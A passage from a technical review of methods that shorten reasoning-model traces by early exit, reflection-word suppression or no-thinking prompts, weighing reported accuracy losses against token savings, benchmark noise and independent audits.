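| NoWait, Wang and colleagues | 3 models, 3 mathematics sets; also image and video questions | 13% to 31% in mathematics | −2.2 to +6.0 on single mathematics sets | over 12 points, small Qwen3 models on AIME 2025 |
| Thinking-token ban, Ding and colleagues | 1 model, 6 sets | 31% | +0.1 as printed, −0.6 as a plain mean | 1.7, AIME 2024 |
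| Certainty-guided, Huang and colleagues | 6 models, 4 sets | 18.5% to 41.9% | −2.0 to +3.0 | 5.0, Qwen3-4B on AMC 2023 |
| Low-probability "Wait", Liu and colleagues | 5 models, 4 mathematics sets and GPQA-Diamond | 8.4% to 18.7% | −0.7 to +0.7 | 4.4, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GPQA-Diamond |
| Experience-driven, Long and colleagues | 3 models, 5 sets | 7.8% to 8.9% | −0.9 to +0.6 as printed | 2.9, two models on AIME 2025 |

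The averages for experience-driven suppression aren't plain means of the five benchmarks either. Plain means give changes of +0.9 points for Qwen3-8B, −0.8 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and +0.1 for QwQ-32B, so the changes are still small and go in both directions.

### What the suppression removed

Blocking a word does not necessarily prevent the check it would have introduced. Liu and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue several times from a point where it had originally written "Wait, let me double-check". One continuation began "Let me double-check", and another "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake". They write that when "Wait" is blocked, other likely words can still lead to a necessary reflection, and they treat this as an advantage. If so, it may partly explain why accuracy holds up, and stable accuracy would then be little evidence of what happens when the checks are gone.

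They also tried blocking more words at the 0.9 threshold. Blocking "wait" alone made the traces 19% shorter, blocking "alternatively" as well made them 27% shorter, and adding "but" made them 44% shorter. Average accuracy was 64.9% without blocking and fell to 64.2%, 63.8% and 62.4% respectively. It's hard to say how much of the extra text removed was checking, since "but" also has many ordinary uses in a solution.

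NoWait bans a list of words that includes "check" and "verify", but Wang and colleagues say it doesn't prohibit reflection. In one AMC problem, Qwen3-32B under NoWait still discards a false root and substitutes its solution into both original equations. Without the ban, it derives much the same algebra five times. In this example, the ban removed the repeated derivations and left one useful check. That is a good reason to use NoWait, but it isn't evidence that checking does nothing.

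Inserted sentences can fail in a similar way. Long and colleagues found that the instruction "No need to check" sometimes led the model to write "Wait, but let me check" and start again. A firmer sentence worked better, but some loops remained, so the researchers had to switch the detector off for three steps after each insertion.

Suppressing reflection can also change the first answer, so the 11-point loss on AMC 2023 from blocking every reflection word could come from worse first answers, fewer corrections of wrong ones, or both. The effect of experience-driven suppression is ambiguous in the same way, because it removes checks on intermediate results, many of which presumably come before the first answer.

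### Traces that no longer run out of room

Some of the accuracy under suppression comes from more responses finishing within the token limit. Ding and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens per response, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 7,410 tokens on AIME 2024 without suppression, so a large share of its responses must have hit the limit. It scored 21.8%. Liu and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens, and the same model scored 31.7% on the same competition. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the ten-point gap suggests that the tighter limit lowered the baseline that Ding and colleagues compared suppression with.

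They also report that failures due to excessive reflection and truncation fell from 86% to 37% under the ban. If these are shares of the wrong answers on MATH-500, as the context suggests, the accuracy figures give a rough breakdown:

| Share of all MATH-500 problems | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong because of excessive reflection or truncation | about 18% | about 8% |
| Wrong for other reasons | about 3% | about 14% |
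| All wrong answers | 20.8% | 22.3% |

The ban cut failures of the first type by roughly ten points, but other errors grew by about eleven. Many of the new errors probably come from traces that would have run out of room and now end with a wrong answer. Others may come from mistakes that a reflection would have corrected. Average accuracy looks almost the same with or without the ban, so it doesn't show how much the removed reflections helped.

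NoWait's limit of 32,768 tokens is higher, but Wang and colleagues also count a trace that reaches it as wrong. QwQ-32B averaged 15,240 tokens on AIME 2025, so some of its traces may have reached the limit too. Shortening a looping trace saves money for anyone who pays for tokens, but it isn't evidence about the checks in traces that would have finished anyway.

### Skipping the trace altogether

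The most direct method is to have the model answer without a reasoning trace of its own. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) does this by putting a ready-made trace in the model's input. The trace contains only "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" and the end-of-thinking marker, so the model goes straight to its reply. The paper reports that, at equal token budgets, these replies did as well as or better than those with normal thinking, especially when the budget was small.

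This result is useful to anyone with a small token budget, but it provides little evidence about verification. Suppose a model normally reaches its first answer after 3,000 tokens and stops after 5,000, while its no-thinking reply reaches an answer after 700. At a budget of 1,000 tokens, the thinking model has to answer from an unfinished solution. At 3,000, it has a first answer but no room to check it. Parity at either budget would therefore mean only that two ways of reaching an answer perform equally well. The comparison would involve verification only above 3,000 tokens.

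At larger budgets, the no-thinking model can use the spare tokens to write several replies and return the most common answer. But comparing independent answers is itself a way of checking. If voting were as accurate as one long trace, that would show that voting can replace the checks inside the trace, not that those checks had no effect. No-thinking prompts remove the rest of the reasoning along with the checks, so a large drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the checks were valuable.

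The prompt doesn't always stop the model from thinking, either. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tried it on three distilled DeepSeek models in *The Zero-Step Thinking*.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy and tokens with thinking | Accuracy and tokens with the no-thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 93.0%, 4,100 | 78.0%, 781 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 47.5%, 8,447 | 19.2%, 688 |
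| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | MATH-500 | 94.0%, 3,462 | 94.2%, 3,550 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 62.1%, 6,690 | 62.6%, 6,576 |

The 32B model keeps its accuracy but writes as much as before, so it has presumably moved its reasoning into the reply, as some models do after a forced exit. The 7B model does write less, and it loses 15 points on one benchmark and 28 on the other. Huang and colleagues also found no shortening in QwQ-32B, which wrote slightly more on AIME 2024 with the no-thinking prompt than without it. Unchanged accuracy therefore means little unless the output also became shorter.

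Tan and colleagues tested whether a model can choose the right mode for each question before it starts to think. They call this mode selection and treat it as a harder version of early exit, because it must rely on only the question and a ready-made trace, while an exit rule can use the trace so far. They applied six early-exit methods, including DEER and Dynasor-CoT, at this starting point.

None of the methods worked reliably. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a method that asks the model to rate its own confidence cut tokens by more than half on both MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, but lost 10.4 and 18.2 points respectively. DEER stayed within half a point of full thinking on both, but saved only 4.6% and 2.1% of tokens. Methods that used the model's internal signals generally did better than prompt-based ones, although their results varied between models and benchmarks. Tan and colleagues conclude that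 the information a model provides before it starts reasoning isn't enough to decide how much reasoning a question needs.

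## How large is an average loss of two or three points?

Most methods that cut a trace short or suppress its reflections report average losses of three points or less. Whether that is small depends on how many errors the model already made, how much harm a wrong answer does, and how precisely a benchmark can measure the difference. Kang and colleagues have the most useful data because they measured the value of the text after the first answer in two ways. They compared first and final answers within complete traces, and they stopped a model at its first answer and scored its reply.

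### What changed after the first answer

The researchers collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model solved every AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problem 32 times, 83 AMC problems four times, and MATH-500 and the 675 problems of OlympiadBench once. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, extracted the candidate answers, and a separate program marked them right or wrong. When they repeated the extraction with a second model and a second prompt, the first answers appeared in much the same places.

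Kang and colleagues then compared each candidate answer with the one before it. In over 90% of these pairs, both answers were right or the model repeated the same wrong answer. Changes from wrong to right made up less than 2% in most cases. They conclude that reflections rarely correct anything.

The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfect checker would mostly confirm earlier answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 first answers right, always corrects a wrong one at its next attempt, and states five answers per trace, about the average for Qwen3-8B. Its 100 traces would contain 400 pairs of successive answers, of which 20 would be corrections and the other 95% confirmations. We should therefore compare the observed 2% with a ceiling of about 5%. The real models fall well short of that ceiling, but they still make a fair share of the possible corrections.

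The accuracy figures show this more directly. They are plain averages over the five benchmarks.

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Gain (points) | Tokens before first answer | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 2.4 | 8,692 | 2,240 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 2.9 | 5,061 | 894 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 2.8 | 6,149 | 1,259 |
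| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 3.5 | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 1.6 | 7,900 | 2,633 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3.1 | 3,763 | 1,005 |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 3.0 | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 1.5 | 7,189 | 3,114 |

Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first answer adds 1.4 to 3.5 points and takes up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. The token counts above give a somewhat lower range, 15% to 41%. They describe the gain as limited for the number of tokens used, but they also found that traces with more of this reflection made better training data.

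The gain is rescues minus spoilings, so Qwen3-8B must have rescued at least 3.5% of all problems. Its first answers were wrong on 18.8% of problems, so it repaired nearly a fifth or more of those wrong answers. On MATH-500 its accuracy rose from 92.2% to 97.4%, which would mean it repaired at least two thirds of its wrong first answers there.

That last figure is probably too high. Human reviewers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for the first answer, that value will usually count as wrong, and the model's real first answer will look like a rescue. A 6% error rate on 500 traces would produce up to 30 such cases, and the whole gain on MATH-500 is 26 problems. The extractor presumably also misses some wrong first answers, which hides real rescues. We don't know how often this happens, because the reviewers saw only the lines that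 the extractor had picked.

### Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer

For the second measurement, Kang and colleagues trained a detector, built on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to recognise sentences that contain a candidate answer. The detector reads the question and one sentence of the trace at a time. When it first detects a candidate answer, the software ends Qwen3-8B's trace and makes the model reply. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and average length from 15,125 tokens to 10,601.

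A milder variant adds a classifier that Kang and colleagues trained to predict, from the problem statement alone, whether a trace would contain a wrong answer followed by a right one. If the classifier predicts this, the software lets the model continue up to its third answer. This variant scored 81.8%, a loss of 2.9 points, and used 11,414 tokens, 24.5% fewer.

The stricter exit lost 3.8 points, more than any of the eight models gained after the first answer. Much of the explanation is simply that Qwen3-8B had the largest gain, 3.5 points, so the two measurements of the same model nearly agree. But the agreement exists only in the average:

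| Benchmark | First answer right, in complete traces | Right after exit at first answer | Right with full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 65.0% | 70.8% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 76.9% | 80.2% |

If the exit only removed what followed the first answer, the first two columns would match. But on AIME and AMC, the exit scored lower than the first answers, by up to 3.8 points. The most likely cause is false alarms, in which the detector mistakes a step for the answer. The detector sees one sentence at a time, so it can easily misread one such as "So N = 204", which could be either. After a false alarm, the model must answer from unfinished working and may miss a problem that its first answer would have got right. Qwen3-8B writes more than 10,000 tokens before its first answer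 on AIME, against about 2,500 on MATH-500, so the detector has far more sentences to misjudge on AIME. Kang and colleagues do not report the detector's error rate.

On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the early exit did better than the first answers. The detector may have missed some first answers and so let the model do some of its checking. The model may also have reworked its answer in the reply, or the extractor may have marked too many first answers wrong. Reworking seems rare when the model is confident. When the researchers prepared their training data, they cut traces at a candidate answer, and the reply departed from that answer less than 0.5% of the time. However, they used only traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times, so the test left out cases where the model was hesitant.

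The loss of 3.8 points therefore includes some damage from stopping in the wrong place as well as the value of the missing checks. It also understates the value of those checks wherever the exit came late. The text after the first answer is probably still worth around three points for this model, since the two measurements have different flaws but give similar averages.

### Errors added and tokens saved

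When accuracy falls from 84.7% to 80.9%, the error rate rises from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the model makes about a quarter more mistakes. On MATH-500 the error rate more than doubles, from 2.6% to 5.6%, or from 13 wrong answers to 28.

The relative increase in errors matters most to someone who relies on the answers without checking them, because it shows how much the number of mistakes reaching them grows. It can also exaggerate a small change, since a rise from one error in a thousand to two is also a doubling. A loss in points doesn't show the relative change, so three points look the same on MATH-500 and AMC, although on AMC they raise errors by less than half.

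Neither figure takes account of the savings. For that we can divide the tokens saved per problem by the share of answers lost:

> (15,125 − 10,601) / 0.038 ≈ 119,000 tokens saved for each right answer lost

The lost answers here are net of any that the exit gained. A more aggressive exit saves fewer tokens for each lost answer. By changing the thresholds of the detector and the classifier, Kang and colleagues produced one version that lost one point and cut tokens by 12.0%, and another that lost 8.12 points and cut them by 40.7%. The first saves about 182,000 tokens for each lost answer, and the second about 76,000.

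Whether a right answer is worth 119,000 tokens depends on the use. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the price of error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one mistake. They suggest perhaps $1 for a search engine in an online shop and more than $100 for medical note-taking. For a medical diagnosis, they calculate $333 from malpractice payouts, though they also quote about $1,000.

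If a million output tokens cost $1, the tokens saved per lost answer are worth 12 cents, and on cost alone the early exit loses money in all of these examples. At $10 per million, it would save money only where a mistake costs less than $1.19.

Early exit also saves time. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, 119,000 tokens take about 20 minutes to write. Zellinger and Thomson value waiting at $1 a minute in the medical notes example, so early exit saves about $20 of someone's time for each lost answer. That is less than a $100 mistake costs, but far more than a $1 mistake does. Whether the loss is small therefore depends on the prices of time and mistakes in a particular use.

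### How precisely a benchmark can measure the loss

The measured losses are not exact, although the discussion above treats them as if they were. One sign of this is that the milder variant scored 89.4% on AMC and the stricter one 90.0%, even though the milder one cut less of the model's reasoning. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Chance affects the measured loss in two ways. A reasoning model usually picks its tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The benchmark's problems are also only a sample of those the model might face.

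AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that a three-point gain from a single run on a set this small is usually noise.

Averaging several answers to each problem reduces random variation in the score but does not eliminate it. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeated a test sixteen times, with eight answers to each AIME 2024 problem every time, and the averages still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The difference between two such independent averages would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a two-point loss would not be unusual by chance alone.

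Kang and colleagues collected 960 AIME 2024 answers from each model, but those answers cover only 30 problems. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that counting repeated answers to one question as independent makes a score look more precise than it is.

When two methods answer the same problems, the best comparison works problem by problem. Miller recommends taking the difference in score on each problem and computing the standard error of the average difference. With one answer per problem, each difference is −1 (the exit lost a right answer), +1 (it gained one) or 0. If the exit loses L answers and gains G out of n, the standard error is, to a close approximation:

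> SE = √( [ (L + G)/n − ((L − G)/n)² ] / n )

The 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If we repeated the test many times with fresh problems, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference. If an early exit loses 20 right answers and gains 10 on a benchmark of 500 problems, the net loss is two points. The standard error is √((30/500 − 0.0004)/500), or 1.09 points, so the interval runs from about −4.1 to +0.1 points.

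Other counts give the same net loss but very different intervals:

| Answers lost | Answers gained | Net change (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −2 | −3.2 to −0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | −2 | −4.1 to +0.1 |
| 60 | 50 | −2 | −6.1 to +2.1 |

Readers can't tell these rows apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies. The interval in the middle row includes zero, so a paper could truthfully report no significant loss. But the interval also includes a loss of four points, which the data support about as well as no loss, so an insignificant result on 500 problems mostly shows that the sample is too small.

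Under plausible assumptions, Miller's sample-size formula shows that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. With the spread from the middle row, detecting a true two-point loss would take about 1,170 questions, more than twice the size of MATH-500. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, warns that a two-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand items.

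To show that a loss is small, researchers can set the largest loss they would accept in advance, then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Roh and Han (2026) did this in *HALT* for search agents, which look up evidence over several rounds before answering. They set the limit at two points. On 1,000 questions from one benchmark, their stopping rule cut search rounds by 45%, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +0.8. Because the interval included losses of more than two points, they reported that the rule had failed the test, although a conventional test would have found no significant loss.

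The MATH-500 result for Qwen3-8B is one case in which the loss is clear even without separate counts of the answers gained and lost. The full traces got only 13 problems wrong, so early exit can have gained at most 13 answers. It finished 15 behind, so it can have lost at most 28. Those maximums give the widest possible interval, −5.5 to −0.5 points, which still excludes zero.

### A small loss as a good bargain

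A defender of early exit can accept all of this and reply that nobody promised savings without some loss of accuracy. If exiting early halves the cost and lowers accuracy by two or three points, many users will accept the trade, and they would be right to.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, develop this reply by having the operator choose the acceptable loss beforehand. They count a question as lost if the model answers it correctly with its full reasoning but wrongly after the exit. The operator sets a limit, such as 5% of all questions. The procedure then uses a statistical test on questions with known answers to keep only the exit rules that stay below the limit with a chosen level of confidence, and picks the one that uses the least compute. Accuracy can't fall by more than the share of lost questions, and it usually falls by less, because exiting early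 also saves some correct answers that further reasoning would have made wrong.

With the limit at 5%, the learned rule saved about half of the tokens that Qwen3-32B generated on GSM8K. Across the free-form mathematics sets, Qwen3 models were 2.4 to 2.9 points less accurate with the rule than with full reasoning. But a simple fixed budget with the same limit saved a third of the tokens on GSM8K, and it saved more than the learned rule on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro.

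This is a good argument for using early exit, but it accepts some loss of accuracy, so it doesn't support the claim that the removed checks made no difference on average. The trade-off also holds only for the kind of question on which the operator tested it. When Dong and colleagues applied rules that had passed on one benchmark to another, the share of lost questions exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairings, and they had to recalibrate on the new questions to bring it back under the limit.

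## Do the small losses hold up in independent tests?

The researchers who designed these methods measured most of the losses described so far, and they chose the models, settings and competing methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten early-exit methods that other people had designed. They used five open models and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, programming and factual questions. The losses were often much larger than in the original papers. DEER, which had raised average accuracy in its own paper, lowered it on mathematics and science for all five models, by 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points.

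### One stored trace for ten methods

Two methods tested in separate runs may get different results by chance alone. To prevent this, Nguyen and colleagues had each model answer a question with full reasoning and stored the trace. They then replayed the stored tokens to every method as if the model were still writing them. At each checkpoint, the software generated one trial answer and shared it among the methods that needed one. No method had access to text beyond the current checkpoint. When an exit rule fired, the model wrote a fresh final answer from the shortened trace.

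Six of the ten methods have already come up: Dynasor, PUMA, Liu and Wang's agreement rule, DEER, DTSR and TERMINATOR. The other four are CoDE-Stop, EntroCut and Statistical Early Exit, which use the model's confidence or uncertainty, and Thought Calibration, which applies a trained classifier to the model's hidden states. The five models are fairly small, with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters: Gemma 4 E4B from Google, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, and R1-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

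The researchers counted every token that the model generated, including trial answers, ratings and the final reply. Counting them all removes the main doubt about the savings reported for DEER and DTSR, whose own counts apparently left out the checks. The count still assumes that the software can return to its saved state after each trial answer without extra computation.

Nguyen and colleagues also had to change some methods. To save processing, they put DTSR's request for a rating inside the trace, the version that Xiang and colleagues had found less accurate. For programming problems, they allowed longer trial answers. They also left out Dynasor, PUMA and the agreement rule there, because these would need a complete program for each comparison.

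### The hindsight reference

The audit compares each method with three references. With no thinking, the model answers at once, and with full thinking, it finishes its trace. The third, which the audit calls an oracle, picks the amount of reasoning for each question in hindsight. Each model answered every question after several preset amounts, and the oracle takes the smallest one that gave a right answer. If none did, the question counts as wrong.

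The efficiency measure, target-integrated token efficiency or TITE, multiplies two fractions:

> TITE = (method's gain over no thinking / oracle's gain over no thinking) × (oracle's tokens / method's tokens)

Gains are measured in accuracy. A method that does worse than no thinking scores zero, and the second fraction can't exceed 1. On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b scored 38.5% with no thinking, 62.4% with the oracle and 52.8% with DEER, so DEER achieved 60% of the oracle's gain. DEER's TITE was only 0.074, so it must have used about eight times as many tokens as the oracle.

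A method with a low TITE can still save tokens. Statistical Early Exit, which hardly ever stopped the model and whose results barely differ from full thinking, scored 0.038 on the same test. By the same calculation, it used about 14 times as many tokens as the oracle, so DEER used little more than half as many as Statistical Early Exit.

The oracle is also an unfair standard, because it gets several attempts at each question and is counted correct if any of them is right. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses has an 87.5% chance of being right at least once in three independent attempts. Attempts from the same trace aren't independent, so the effect is smaller, but some of the oracle's lead over full thinking must be luck. The comparison with full thinking is a better measure of how much accuracy early exit loses.

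### Mathematics and science

The first domain combines AIME 2026, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and a subset of MMLU-Pro. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No thinking | Full thinking | Oracle | DEER | PUMA | DTSR, in-trace | CoDE-Stop | TERMINATOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7 | 59.0 | 70.1 | 57.3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 30.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 70.4 | 60.1 | 45.0 |
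| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9 | 80.2 | 86.5 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3 | 82.1 | 89.1 | 74.0 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 63.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 29.7 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 51.7 | 50.4 | 28.6 |

On gpt-oss-20b, DEER lost 5.1 points of accuracy, which means 29% more wrong answers, and CoDE-Stop more than doubled the errors. PUMA lost 2.5 to 3.7 points on four of the models but 15.1 on Qwen3.5-4B. Statistical Early Exit kept full accuracy almost everywhere because it saved so little. Nguyen and colleagues also tried stopping when enough of the methods agreed, but this did no better than the best single methods.

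TERMINATOR shows the largest gap between an original paper's results and the audit's. It was the best method in most of its designers' own comparisons, but in the audit it lowered R1-Qwen3-8B's score from 74.9% to 28.6%, slightly below the score with no thinking. However, TERMINATOR has to be trained for each model, and Nguyen and colleagues did that training themselves. Their labels marked the nearest position from which the model could give a valid answer, whereas Nagle and colleagues had marked the passage that first derived the final answer. If the model reached some of those valid answers by luck, the classifier would have learned to stop too soon, so the drop may reflect the retraining as much as the method.

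The audit ran the methods that need no training in their default settings, which were chosen on other models. DEER's confidence threshold of 0.95, for example, comes from experiments on older Qwen models, and a newer model may reach it sooner. The results therefore show what a user gets by applying a published method to a new model without tuning the method. Tuning would probably reduce the losses.

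### Code and factual questions

The programming benchmark is LiveCodeBench. The factual set combines TruthfulQA with HaluEval, a collection of yes-or-no questions about whether a text contains invented facts. The next table shows how many points full thinking adds to a direct answer in each domain, and how many points DEER then gains or loses.

| Model | Mathematics and science: thinking adds | DEER changes | Code: thinking adds | DEER changes | Factual: thinking adds | DEER changes |
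|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.3 | −1.7 | 13.7 | −0.2 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.3 | −5.1 | 12.5 | +1.8 | 7.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3 | −11.6 | 17.0 | −5.4 | 4.5 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.8 | −8.1 | 17.4 | −8.5 | 4.8 | −5.4 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | −3.4 | 19.1 | −1.7 | 4.6 | +2.5 |

DEER held up fairly well on code for three of the five models, but other methods did not. EntroCut lowered R1-Qwen3-8B's score from 38.2% to 26.7%, and CoDE-Stop lowered it to 22.6%, not far above the 19.1% the model scored with no thinking. On Qwen3.5-9B, the in-trace DTSR scored 34.2%, below the 35.6% the model scored by answering directly.

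The results were strangest on factual questions. Thinking adds little there, but on both Qwen3.5 models, seven of the ten methods scored lower than no thinking. Qwen3.5-4B got 56.9% with full thinking and 52.4% with none, but 46.5% with DEER and 45.5% with CoDE-Stop. One possible reason is that TruthfulQA's questions invite a misconception, and a model may raise it early and reject it only later. Exiting between the two would leave the misconception as the most recent idea in the trace. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

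With R1-Qwen3-8B, by contrast, six methods beat full thinking on the factual questions, DEER by 2.5 points. For this model and this kind of question, later reasoning seems to do about as much harm as good.

### Right answers lost later in the trace

To measure such harm, Nguyen and colleagues took each exit that had produced a right answer and looked at the answers that other methods got from later points in the same trace. They report the average share of those later answers that were wrong:

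| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | R1-Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500 | 3.6% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13.3% | 17.3% | 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.7% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| HaluEval | 6.6% | 20.6% | 3.1% |

These rates are based on forced answers at intermediate points, not the first and final answers of a complete trace, so they are not spoiling rates. They also include lucky guesses. If a model guesses the right letter on GPQA-Diamond, its next guess will be wrong three times in four, even though it has lost no knowledge. Lucky guesses are very unlikely on AIME, and the rate there is low for most of the models.

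A second test separated real reversals from chance. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of answering correctly at two points in a trace. If it answers eight times at each point, it could easily get seven right at the earlier point and five at the later one, an apparent drop of 25 percentage points. The researchers therefore picked exit points at random, generated eight answers at each, and fitted the closest accuracy curve that never falls. They then simulated how large the apparent drops would be if accuracy followed that curve.

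The drops were larger than the simulation predicted, by 1.2 points on average and by 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. So further reasoning sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, contrary to what some methods assume. But the average effect is small, and overall accuracy still rose with more reasoning. The test covers only part of the data because it needed up to 512 answers for a single trace.

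The audit sorts failed exits into those that came before the model had reached a reliable answer, those that came after it had permanently lost a right answer, and those from traces that switched between right and wrong at least ten times. On gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, the two models shown, most methods failed mainly by stopping too early. This was especially true of TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop, and less so of DEER and EntroCut.

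The audit's losses are limited evidence about verification because the audit puts exits that come before any answer in the same category as exits at a wrong first answer that the model would later have corrected. Only the second kind removes a useful check, since the first cuts off the working before there is an answer to check. The large losses show that exit rules often stop in the wrong place, but not that the text after the first answer adds ten or twenty points. The measurements by Kang and colleagues suggest that it adds much less.

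### Weaker support for answers that are still right

An early exit can preserve a model's answer but lose the reasoning behind it. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, score from 10 to 100 how well the remaining trace supported the final answer. They did this for four of the models on four benchmarks, sampling right and wrong answers separately.

With full thinking, right answers usually scored between 85 and 95. After a DEER exit, right answers scored 4 to 7 points lower on LiveCodeBench, 6 to 11 lower on MMLU-Pro and 10 to 27 lower on TruthfulQA. The largest drop came from TERMINATOR on Qwen3.5-4B, where right answers to TruthfulQA scored about 18, which was 73 points lower than with full thinking. The traces behind those answers contained almost no argument. The model may have known the answers without reasoning, or guessed them.

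Part of the drop is unavoidable because the judge scores the text that remains after the exit. A verification passage supports an answer, so removing one should lower the score even if the answer was never in doubt. The scores also come from a single automated judge, and a convincing trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. Still, an early exit leaves less evidence for someone who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust an answer, and a benchmark that grades only final answers can't measure that loss.

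### Reasoning that resumes after a forced exit

All of these tests assume that the model stops reasoning when the software signals it to stop. The audit checked this by searching each reply for thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". Nearly 50% of Qwen3.5-4B's replies contained such signs after early exits, and the rate stayed substantial after later ones. Gemma 4 E4B's rate was about 20% after early exits and close to zero after late ones. gpt-oss-20b almost never resumed reasoning. A word search makes mistakes, since "actually" can appear in an ordinary reply, but such mistakes can't explain differences this large between models.

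Koh and colleagues ran DEER and Dynasor on four models and five benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond) and measured how often the reply contained a second end-of-thinking marker, the clearest sign that the model had resumed thinking. With DEER, a second marker appeared in 34% of QwQ-32B's replies and 16% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's, but in under 3% of replies from Qwen3-14B and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

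Several findings suggest that the text before the second marker is the reasoning that the exit was meant to remove. In the most closely examined case, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with DEER on MATH-500, a second marker never appeared when the model had ended its trace on its own. It was rare when the exit removed less than a fifth of the trace, and appeared in about 40% of replies when the exit removed more than nine tenths. The text before the second marker also tended to be longer when the exit had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67. This text contained many second thoughts. In the AIME replies that resumed reasoning, its median length was 4,674 tokens, including 22 uses of "Wait". After the second marker, the median number of uses was zero.

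Koh and colleagues then made it harder for the model to resume. When a model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention. They raised the weight on the inserted marker while the model wrote its reply, because they suspected the model was partly ignoring it. The model resumed less often and its replies were shorter. The table gives their averages over the five benchmarks. The reductions in length are calculated from their token counts, which do not appear to include trial answers.

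| Model and method | Trace shorter by | Trace plus reply shorter by | Accuracy, full thinking | Accuracy, early exit | Accuracy, early exit with more attention to the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 44% | 9% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 57% | 25% | 83.1% | 84.2% | 80.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DEER | 22% | 4% | 76.9% | 73.3% | 75.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Dynasor | 45% | 14% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
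| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 32% | 26% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 64% | 40% | 83.5% | 73.3% | 74.5% |

On QwQ-32B, Dynasor cut the reasoning section by more than half but the full output by only a quarter, because the model did part of the removed reasoning in its reply. Accuracy rose by one point. When the model paid more attention to the marker, that gain became a loss of 2.8 points. The true loss may be larger, because 15% of the replies still contained a second marker.

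Resumed reasoning can therefore make removing text look less harmful and more efficient than it is. The model may do the missing checks after the marker, which protects its accuracy, and a count of only the tokens in the trace leaves out the tokens those checks use.

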